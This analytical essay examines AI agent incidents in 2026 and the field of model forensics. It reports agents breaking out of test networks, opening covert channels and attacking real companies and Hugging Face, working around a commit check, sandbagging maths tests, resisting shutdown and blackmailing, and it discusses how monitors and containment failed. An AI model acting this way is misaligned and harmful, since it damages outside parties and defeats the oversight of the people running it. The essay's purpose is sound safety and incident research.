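Anthropic uses *recklessness* to mean persisting with a task even when this could lead to harm. This is looser than the usual sense, in which a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. An agent could fit Anthropic's definition without having noticed the risk, so the label alone is weak evidence of what the agent knew. Opus 4.7 comes closer to the usual sense because it knew that the company was real, although it took the matching name and the working connection as signs that the company was in scope, and almost never questioned this.

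Anthropic still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause", meaning the most immediate one, but says that the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. The company relies on several layers of protection, including closed networks, monitoring and the model's own training, and expects that any one of them will sometimes fail. A model that behaves well only while the network is closed adds little protection, because it fails just when the developer needs it. Anthropic therefore concludes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

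This is mainly a claim about how a model ought to behave, but it also affects causal reports. Investigators call a missing network guard a cause because somebody was relying on it. If the developer was also relying on the model to stay out of strangers' systems, the model's failure to do so belongs in the report for the same reason. This is compatible with AISI's principle that good containment should not depend on the model's choices, because the people who build the network and the people who train the model should each assume that the other's safeguard will fail.

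Listing the model's conduct as a cause does not clear the developer either, because a decision by people was behind that conduct, just as one was behind the open network. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable, and because weak evidence suggested that training on these tasks made the model lazy. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, although it has found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

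The revised verdict is also narrower than "misalignment" may suggest. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the exercises, and reported no coordination between agents or attempts at concealment. It regards the behaviour as a more severe form of something it had seen before. In an earlier business simulation, for instance, Claude Fable 5 persuaded itself to fix prices, which it had previously called unethical.

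### The reply that guards were missing at OpenAI too

Defenders of the environment view can point to missing guards in the OpenAI case as well. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but it gave them access to a shared package service that had its own internet connection and was not designed to separate its users. OpenAI says that the agents built their first message board in May with credentials the company had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. According to Wijk and colleagues, the July board needed only the permissions for installing packages. An ordinary request went through, so there was no working guard against communication. But the agents did defeat a guard when they reached the internet, and again when they broke into Hugging Face.

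OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability, and it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and system prompt that customers get.

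That last result is the best evidence in the reply, since it suggests that a different harness might have prevented most of the behaviour. But a system prompt consists largely of instructions, which work by changing what the agent chooses to do. The result therefore shows that the agent's conduct depends heavily on the harness and that OpenAI had an easy way to influence it, but it gives no reason to leave that conduct out of the causal account.

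In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service failed on 4 July, the leaders handling the response still did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

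These failures explain how so many agents could find one another and why nobody stopped them for days, but not why agents that had written that Hugging Face was out of scope attacked it anyway. The environment view is also harder to sustain because OpenAI's first repairs stopped the agents only briefly. On 5 and 6 July, the company blocked the known weaknesses in the package service, removed the shared credentials from new runs and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

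After OpenAI patched the service and closed the original openings, agents running on the same research model went looking for new ones. A defender can answer that OpenAI should have removed the service instead of patching it, and OpenAI did later remove it from the research environment. That is a fair criticism of the containment, but it doesn't account for the agents' search.

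## The view that a bad action alone does not show motive

Investigators may know that an agent's action helped cause an incident without knowing why the agent took it. Some researchers argue that the action alone cannot show the motive, because quite different motives can lead to the same action. They want investigations that could conclude either that the model made a mistake or that there is a strong case that it knowingly acted against its user's wishes.

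Researchers who hold this view first called their work *model incrimination* and later *model forensics*, a less accusatory name. Early case studies appeared in *Why did my model do that?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026). *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the same line of research, sets out the method. These researchers use "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. This definition leaves open whether models have anything like human wishes.

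### How an investigation works

Under the protocol, an investigator first reads the model's chain of thought and collects hypotheses about why it acted. The chain of thought may be misleading, so the investigator uses it only as a source of hypotheses. The investigator then works out what each hypothesis predicts, changes the prompt or the environment, and runs the model again to see which predictions hold. Investigators can't check their conclusions against a model's true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

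An early case study shows why the second step is needed. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. In its reasoning, it gave ethical, legal and financial grounds, often several at once. Ethics was not the reason it cited most often, but when Singh and colleagues removed the ethically troubling content, the disclosure rate fell to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change.

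In the same study, moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed the disclosure rate on its own. After the investigators had removed several other motives, including the signs that the company was misleading investors, the move to Sweden cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Testing one factor at a time would have made the country seem irrelevant.

*Model Incrimination* applies the protocol to six environments in which agents do something worrying. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, takes shortcuts on a coding task. In a second, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, deliberately scores badly on a maths test. The paper also finds that reward hacking is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones, so the same cheat may need different explanations in different models.

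### The blocked commit

Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcut is the fullest example of the method. The task was to add an automatic check for a common type of error to a software library, add a small marker file, and commit that file (save it to the project's history). The check ran before every commit, and it blocked this one because the library already contained many errors. The model could either fix them all or violate the prompt by working around the check, which it did in 13% of runs.

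The model's chain of thought often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". These suggested laziness, meaning a tendency to do whatever takes less effort. The alternative explanation was that the model mistakenly thought it was not supposed to fix the errors.

If the model was avoiding work, it should have used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors. This fits laziness, but it doesn't exclude a misunderstanding of the task, because a model might sensibly assume that someone who asked for one marker file would welcome three small repairs but not three hundred. To test this, the investigators described the situation in the third person and asked what should be done. A model that had misunderstood the task should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone, but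 Kimi never did.

Another case study with the same model shows a weakness in the third-person check. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by reading a file that contained a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when investigators asked about it as a continuation of its own run, but never when they showed it the whole run as an outside observer. A correct third-person answer is therefore good evidence that the model can tell what the user wants, but weaker evidence that it applied this judgement while working.

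Even if the model acted out of laziness, it may or may not have known that the developer would disapprove. The investigators reasoned that a model that knew would try to hide the workaround. They let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the workaround, and a broad one would catch it. If Kimi was hiding something, it should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating than after an honest run, but the investigators never saw this happen.

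*If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that "we could easily be wrong". The model may have realised that it was in a test, or it may not have understood what the choice of review implied. It may have been willing to cut a corner but unwilling to hide it.

A model can knowingly go against the user's intent without hiding it, which weakens concealment as a test of motive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports examples from coding tasks that included a faulty test, which a correct solution could not pass. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke the rules in 83 of 120 episodes by rewriting its solution to pass the test, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its episodes and never mentioned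 the problem. An investigator looking only for concealment would have found nothing in those 70 Kimi K3 episodes, even though the model had plainly noticed the problem.

### Innocent explanations and the tests behind them

The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. Some of these explanations are supported by much better tests than others.

DeepSeek R1 took a maths test whose documentation said that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of the subject removed. R1 often scored low deliberately (*sandbagging*), which looked like an attempt to protect itself. Its chain of thought suggested that it had read the passage as a request to do badly. Singh and colleagues moved the passage to a log of changes, with a note that developers had taken it out of the documentation so that models would not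 see it. R1 could still read about the consequences, but the passage no longer looked like an instruction. This change and a separate set of clarifications removed nearly all the sandbagging. Moving the passage is a good test of motive because R1 still had as much reason to protect itself.

Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, but it often put the answers to the practice questions in the prompt instead. It stopped when the harness made it state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators attributed the copying to poor judgement. But the model could also infer from the question that somebody cared about copied answers, so the question might equally have stopped a model that knew copying was wrong but expected nobody to mind.

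Hopman and colleagues, whose work the essay summarises, studied models that blackmailed people when threatened with deletion. The prompt included an instruction to analyse what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. The instruction was clearly a major cause, but it was not a request for blackmail, and the remaining 18% still needs an explanation.

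The list also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which took overly aggressive actions that its users would not have endorsed. Anthropic attributed these actions to the model's drive to complete the user's goals, which outweighed its concern about risk. This explanation counts against a hidden agenda, but it does not make the actions mistakes by the essay's definition, because an overzealous agent may know that the user would object. Anthropic found a similar readiness to press on in its September assessment of the intrusions and called it misalignment.

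### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns models that prevented their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the program, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

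Critics pointed out that the models had conflicting instructions, since they could not finish the problems if they let the computer shut down. Palisade responded with prompts that specified which instruction took priority. Sabotage became less common, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs after being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who also advised the early forensic case studies, examined the conflict in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They rebuilt the environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, counting any response other than proceeding immediately to shutdown as a failure. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without any instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when told in advance to comply. When it still failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that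 it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress.

The investigators then told the model that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

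Part of the disagreement stems from how the prompts were worded. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication in Palisade's environment, found that o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with wording based on Google DeepMind's. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

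Palisade's later results show that clear instructions do not work on every model. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one of Palisade's stricter prompts told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but it rose from 93% to 97% in xAI's Grok 4. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that explicit instructions had also reduced but again not eliminated resistance in simulated trials with a robot. Google DeepMind's experiments covered only Gemini and two OpenAI models, so they cannot explain Grok 4's behaviour.

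The two groups disagree less about motive than the talk of a "survival drive" suggests. Schlatter and colleagues reported that models often said they had disabled the program to finish their task, and treated self-preservation as one hypothesis among several. Every model they tested resisted more after being warned that it would "never run again", but they cautioned that this prompt was unrealistic. Google DeepMind found that a similar threat had no effect once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. Both findings could be correct if such a threat matters only when the instructions leave that priority unclear, much as the client's country mattered only after other motives were removed.

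Researchers still disagree about whether ambiguous instructions count as an innocent explanation. A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models had worked out that being shut down would obstruct their goal, and that an explicit order merely outweighed this reasoning. The critic expects such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that prompts can forbid every harmful action it might lead to. One of the investigators replied that the results can be explained by a model trying to do the particular task it was given, so they are not evidence of a general drive to survive.

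The critic's point is more useful for an incident report. Clearer instructions might well have prevented a given incident, but instructions for real work always leave something out, and a developer needs to know what the agent tends to do in situations they don't cover. Palisade's results do not show, however, that most models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that most of the results for twelve other models in Palisade's tests could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

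### When removing the behaviour does not clear the model

Google DeepMind's argument relies on the inference that if a change that clears up a misunderstanding also ends the bad behaviour, the misunderstanding probably caused it. This inference is common in model forensics, but a dispute about o3 shows how it can go wrong.

Singh and colleagues found that two changes removed DeepSeek R1's sandbagging, then tried them on o3, which had also scored low on purpose in the maths test. The sandbagging disappeared again, and they wrote that instruction ambiguity "fully explained" it in both models. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected in the comments. That study had varied the consequence of scoring well, and o3 scored low when the consequence was losing deployment or abilities, but not when it was something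 unrelated. Confusion alone about whether to do well should not have produced this difference.

One of the post's authors replied that the pattern might still be confusion. The user's prompt began by saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a threat to deployment contradicted the prompt. The author suggested settling the point by removing deployment from the prompt and varying the consequences again. The critic already had data from 200 runs per condition. Under many prompts that did not mention deployment, o3 still sandbagged to a statistically significant degree when a high score would make it lose deployment or abilities. The effect was not significant when the consequences were unrelated. The author, who had already expressed regret for the strong wording of the conclusion, agreed that this answered the objection.

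The critic argued more broadly that some combination of prompt changes can almost always be found that makes a bad behaviour vanish. If so, its disappearance is weak evidence about the original motive. The post's author fairly replied that the team had not searched for such a combination. It had designed the changes to remove R1's confusion, never told either model not to sandbag, and applied the changes to o3 without further adjustment. Even so, the results of those changes had supported confusion as the explanation, and the other experiments undermined it. The critic claims only that a wish to avoid the consequences explains part of o3's behaviour, and the author considers that plausible.

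The same difficulty affects predictions that fail. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends giving substantial weight to a specific prediction that comes true but very little to one that fails, because the experiment may have been badly built. This is sensible for a single test, but an investigator who applies it to every test will find it hard to abandon their first hypothesis. The essay also suggests the remedy, which is a positive control. If the review-scope test had first caught a model known to hide its cheating, its failure to catch Kimi would be much stronger evidence.

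### What past false alarms can establish

A record of false alarms is a good reason to start out sceptical. If nine in ten past alarms had been mistakes, the odds that the next one is a knowing violation would start at one to nine. Evidence nine times as likely after a knowing violation as after a mistake would make the odds even, and a second, independent finding of the same strength would raise them to nine to one. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised and attacked it anyway. A confused agent would seldom write that, so the history of false alarms is only a weak reason to excuse them.

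We can't estimate the starting odds from the ten published cases either, because they were chosen to show that benign explanations are common. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* is more systematic. The institute ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models, randomly switching 12 features of the environment on and off. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. These included whether people were monitoring the model and whether their aims conflicted with its own. The other six included clarified instructions and incidental details such as the date.

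Strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in how often models acted against people's intentions. AISI takes this as a sign that such behaviour partly reflects genuine misalignment in these situations. The exact share means little, since it depends on which features AISI chose to test. AISI acknowledges that a conflict of goals might increase bad behaviour just by drawing the model's attention to the opportunity. But misunderstanding alone would not easily explain why the strategic features mattered so much.

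More capable models may make the problem harder. A model that wanted to act against its developer would do best to wait until its action could pass for a mistake. The investigator would then find an innocent explanation whether or not the model was confused, so finding one would no longer be evidence of innocence. Looking for patterns across many runs may help, because there is no reason to expect a confused agent's mistakes to happen mainly when they serve its interests or when nobody is watching.

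Nobody yet knows whether forensic methods could catch such a model, because investigators have mostly practised on cases whose true explanation is unknown. The essay proposes building two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and the other by mistake, and checking whether a forensic report incriminates only the first. The essay also describes a rough trial of this idea, in which an agent had to repay a friend. One agent had a secret instruction to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The other agent repaid the friend normally, and the friend's address was then changed to the wrong one throughout the transcript, so that the agent appeared to have sent the money there in good faith.

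## What intent can mean for an AI agent

In that trial, the investigators knew which agent meant to misdirect the money because its prompt contained that instruction. Nobody investigating a real incident starts with that knowledge. Before investigators can say that an agent meant to get past a control, they have to decide what would make that claim true, because people often use "meant" in different senses.

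"Strategic" is one such word. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes a common definition of AI *scheming*, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Suppose a firm's agent needs one figure from a locked folder to finish a report. The firm lets the agent ask an administrator to open the folder and forbids it to force the lock, but the agent forces it.

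Calling this strategic can mean one of three things. The first is only that the agent was pursuing a goal. It needed the figure and may never have seen the rule. The second is that the agent knew about the rule and went ahead anyway. The third is that it forced the lock in order to defeat the rule, and would have done so even if it already had the figure. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe agents that were still trying to pass their tests, which supports the first meaning and counts against the third. It is harder to tell whether the agents knew about the limits.

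### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way to talk about a system's goals without first settling what goes on inside it. Someone taking this stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts anything whose behaviour this method predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Chess players take the stance when they expect a program to protect its queen, which is far easier than tracing its code.

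Dennett regards such beliefs and desires as objective, but an observer can confirm them only by checking how well they predict behavior. Someone who says an agent "wanted" the flag is making predictions that could turn out to be false, such as that the agent would have searched elsewhere if the flag had moved.

The method also allows us to attribute intent to very simple things. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder, but this adds nothing to a description of the switch. Describing an agent's intentions in an incident report is useful only if it predicts something that a simpler description would miss.

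### Intention as the reason for an action

Computer scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into definitions that an investigator can use in calculations. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone who acts to bring about a result would have no reason to act if the result were going to happen anyway.

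Let *a* be the action taken and REF(*a*) a set of alternatives to compare it with. Let EU be expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The agent intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* by doing *a* if some set *O′* that contains *O* satisfies

EU(*a*) ≤ max { EU(*a′*, with *O′* ← *O′*(*a*)) : *a′* ∈ REF(*a*) }

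and no smaller part of *O′* does. The arrow means that the outcomes in *O′* take the values that *a* would have given them, whatever the agent does. In words, once those outcomes are certain, some alternative is at least as good for the agent. Ruling out larger sets than necessary keeps irrelevant outcomes from counting as intended.

An agent that intends to affect an outcome is trying to influence it. To intend a particular result, the agent must also think that result is possible and like it at least as much as any other result it thinks possible. If a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

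In the folder example, suppose a finished report is worth 10 to the agent, an unfinished one is worth 0, and the agent doesn't care about the rule. Forcing the lock always works, so it is worth 10. Asking works only if the administrator is at work, which the agent thinks is true half the time, so asking is worth 5. If the report were certain to be finished either way, asking would also be worth 10, so the agent intends to finish the report. If the rule were certain to be broken either way, asking would still be worth only 5, so the agent doesn't intend to break the rule.

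The agent does intend to open the folder, however, because asking would be as good as forcing if the folder were certain to be open. The verdict therefore depends on which events the investigator treats as separate. If the investigator treats "the folder is open" and "the rule is broken" as a single variable, the agent intends to break the rule. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest merging two events when the person cannot imagine one without the other. The agent could have had the folder opened without breaking the rule, so the investigator should treat them as separate variables here.

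Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition by asking in which circumstances the agent brings a result about. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. An agent following policy *π* intentionally causes the outcomes *O* in a setting *e* if there are an alternative policy *π′*, a set of outcomes *Y* that contains *O*, and a collection *W* of settings for each outcome in *Y*, such that

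EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π′*, with *Y* ← *Y*(*π*) in *W*).

Each outcome in *O* must have *e* in its list of settings, and neither *Y* nor any of the lists may be larger than necessary. In words, the alternative would be as good if the agent could count on those outcomes in just those settings.

The agent at the locked folder has two relevant settings, one where the administrator is at work and one where the administrator is away. Asking would have worked when the administrator was at work, so it becomes as good as forcing if the report is guaranteed when the administrator is away. The agent therefore intentionally causes the finished report only on days when the administrator is away. The earlier definition has no such limit, and Ward and colleagues show that it can produce odd results. For example, a recommendation program might score best when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running.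 Under the earlier definition, the program intends this outcome even though it cannot influence it.

Both definitions of intended outcomes depend on what the agent believes about its situation. Under either one, an agent that sincerely believes a real company is a simulation does not intend to attack a real company.

Both definitions also exclude side effects that the agent foresees but doesn't need. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By the same reasoning, neither an agent that has read the rule about the lock nor one that has never seen it intends to break the rule. The definitions therefore can't distinguish a knowing violation from an innocent one, although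 they can identify an agent that breaks a rule for its own sake.

OpenAI's agents illustrate the difference. Many wanted to fool the scorer, so they intended to defeat that check as a means to their goal. When agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation, the lack of permission was a side effect, because they would have been just as happy to have it. This was true even of the agents that had written that the attack was out of scope. The statement "The agent did not intend to exceed its authority" could therefore be true and still be a very poor excuse.

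Nobody can look up an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which says that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the agent does. They prove that this matches their first definition for an agent that always chooses the best policy and changes policy only when it gains by doing so, but real models fit that description only roughly.

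In one of their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, in which case it had not intended this. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the explicit mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. An investigator who edits a transcript to guarantee an outcome can easily change what the agent knows as well.

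### Four levels of fault

Criminal law has long had to describe people who did not aim at a harm but knew about it or should have known. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for US states, defines four levels of culpability. The Code applies to people and, where relevant, corporations, and using its levels to describe an agent's conduct does not make the agent legally liable. In the table below, forcing the lock also corrupts a colleague's files in the same folder.

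| Level | What it requires for a harmful result | What an investigator might observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Causing the result is the actor's conscious object. | The agent already has the figure but keeps going until the files are corrupt. |
| **Knowledge** | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain. | The agent writes that forcing the lock will corrupt the files, then forces it. |
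| **Recklessness** | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act. | The agent writes that the files might not survive, makes no copy and forces the lock. |
| **Negligence** | The actor is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware, and missing it is a gross departure from reasonable care. | A warning appears in the agent's tool outputs. Its reasoning never mentions the danger, although the same model recognises it when it sees the warning alone. |

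The negligence row is the hardest to establish, because an agent may notice a risk without writing it down. It also requires a standard for what the agent should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of blame allows for this, since it can use the beliefs that someone ought to have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug after failing to read the warnings. For an AI agent, a natural standard is what the same model concludes from the same evidence under less pressure, which avoids holding the agent to an ability it lacks.

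The Code applies the levels separately to each part of an offence. Doing the same for incidents is useful, because an agent may know one fact and be careless about another. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 agents knew that their target was a real company, but may have been only negligent in assuming they had permission to attack it. Anthropic found that the attack was much less common when there were more clues that it was unauthorised, which suggests that these agents had overlooked the question of permission more than they had dismissed it.

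Most reports classify an agent's action as either a knowing violation or a mistake. Recklessness fits neither category, because a reckless agent sees the risk but doesn't know that harm will follow. Negligence is counted as a mistake, along with errors that no amount of care would have prevented. These distinctions affect how to fix the problem, because a clearer warning isn't enough for an agent that saw the risk and accepted it.

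### Anthropic's terms and the problem of motivated misreading

Anthropic's looser use of "recklessness" could cover conduct at any of the four levels, but some of the company's more specific findings are easier to place. Anthropic interrupted copies of Mythos 5 with questions around the time the model settled on publishing its malicious package, and the copies often acknowledged that their actions could affect real systems. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model "knowingly took actions that might be harmful". Under the Code, that is recklessness rather than knowledge, which would require awareness that harm was practically certain.

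The size of the risk also matters. One copy put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. The Code sets no numerical threshold. Its test depends on the nature of the risk and the purpose of the conduct, and even a 5% chance of attacking strangers is hard to justify for a practice flag.

Anthropic also calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation "not only biased but also negligent", because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The model could still have been reckless earlier in the run, or about a different fact.

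"Biased reasoning" describes how an agent arrived at a belief, not its level of fault, and the belief may still be sincere. Under the Code, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it is false. A sincere belief that the internet was simulated would therefore rule out knowledge that it was real, however badly the agent had reasoned. But under the Code, people can also be reckless or negligent in holding a belief. Mythos 5 was reckless if it noticed how weak its reasons were and pressed on, and at most negligent if it never noticed, although the transcript could be the same in both cases.

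The length of the run makes this harder. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it talked itself out of the idea. It published the package about 1,300 actions later. By then, it was producing each new step partly from its own earlier text describing a simulation. It may have been aware of the risk when it chose the plan but sincerely mistaken when it carried it out. The correct answer to what the agent believed may therefore depend on which moment an investigator asks about.

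Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, the law can treat people who avoid confirming what they suspect as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), reproduced by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer. The company had bought its sample abroad, where the fryer carried no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied the design. The Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. It held that deliberate indifference to a known risk is not enough.

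On the published evidence, Mythos 5 meets neither requirement. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity found only weak hints of unspoken doubt, which do not establish that it thought a real internet highly probable. Failing to test whether the internet was real is also different from acting to avoid the answer. The closest Mythos 5 came to such avoidance was remarking that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. Those remarks resemble the indifference that the Court found insufficient, and the model made none of them while considering a harmful action. The internal research model fits the doctrine even less well because it did test whether the internet was real.

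A wilfully blind person believes something and avoids confirming it, but a model that misreads each piece of evidence as it arrives may never form the belief. "Motivated misreading, awareness of the risk unclear" is an awkward verdict, but it describes Mythos 5 more accurately than "it knew" or "it was mistaken".

### The case against attributing intent

Some researchers think even this vocabulary assumes too much. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The ape researchers relied heavily on such anecdotes and seldom asked how often an impressive combination would occur by chance.

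The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could learn language. He recorded and counted Nim's signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. The evidence fitted a more ordinary explanation, that Nim kept signing until the treat arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that menacing cover stories are much of why the results seem threatening. A model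 that wavers between finishing its maths problems and shutting down seems alarming, but one that wavered between two desserts after receiving conflicting instructions about which to recommend would not, even though the two experiments would have the same structure.

Their deeper objection is that a model can play many roles and has no single identity that could hold an intention. Deception, for example, requires an agent to hold an accurate belief privately while conveying a false one. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which reveals little about what the actor wants or would do off stage. Researchers in model forensics have a related worry that one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents the same action as wrong. Anthropic's questioning of Mythos 5 gives some support to the idea that its beliefs were unstable.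 The share of answers acknowledging real-world effects fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the harness condensed the record of the run to save space.

These criticisms apply to some of the 2026 incidents more than others. An incident report is usually an anecdote, and a frightening quotation from one transcript does not show how often the model reasons that way. The objection to contrived stories has less force in the case of the OpenAI test, because nobody wrote it to tempt agents into attacking Hugging Face. The comparison with actors is awkward for Anthropic's incidents. The agents were playing attackers in an exercise, and some of them found evidence that their actions had gone beyond it. A competent actor who notices real bystanders stops any action that could hurt them. For the bystanders, whether the model has a "true self" behind the role matters less than whether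 anything in the system reliably responds to that evidence.

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state what would count as evidence for scheming and to rule out simpler explanations. They do not claim that scheming is impossible. Model forensics defines a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across many situations, and this definition can meet their demand. It is a stricter version of the intentional stance, because the factor has to predict what happens in situations other than the one that suggested it. It does not require a single inner self, and the motive can be as mundane as "Nim signs until food arrives".

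Applied to Anthropic's agents, the definition suggests that they kept looking for a target after theirs disappeared because they had no approved way to stop. This explanation gives engineers something to fix, and it fits the evidence better than a drive to finish the task no matter what, which would also explain why the agents kept going. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was dead.

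A motive of this kind does not show what the agent knew. The same tendency to keep looking could lead an agent to cross a limit it had never noticed or one it had just written down.

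## Was a guard missing or defeated? Fault-tree analysis

It is usually easier to establish how an agent's route came to exist than what the agent knew. But when an incident has several causes, two people can disagree about "the" cause and both be right. Engineers who study accidents in power stations and spacecraft sort such causes with *fault-tree analysis*. They start from the accident and work backwards, identifying at each step which events, alone or together, would have been enough to produce it.

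Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It grew out of a course that more than 200 of the regulator's staff and contractors had taken since 1975. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on fault-tree analysis. An early NASA calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, and the agency avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

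### How a fault tree works

Analysts put the accident at the top of the tree and call it the *top event*. They write the events that could have caused it below and connect them with gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them. The analyst keeps splitting events into their causes until explaining them further is unnecessary or impossible. The events at the bottom are called *basic events*.

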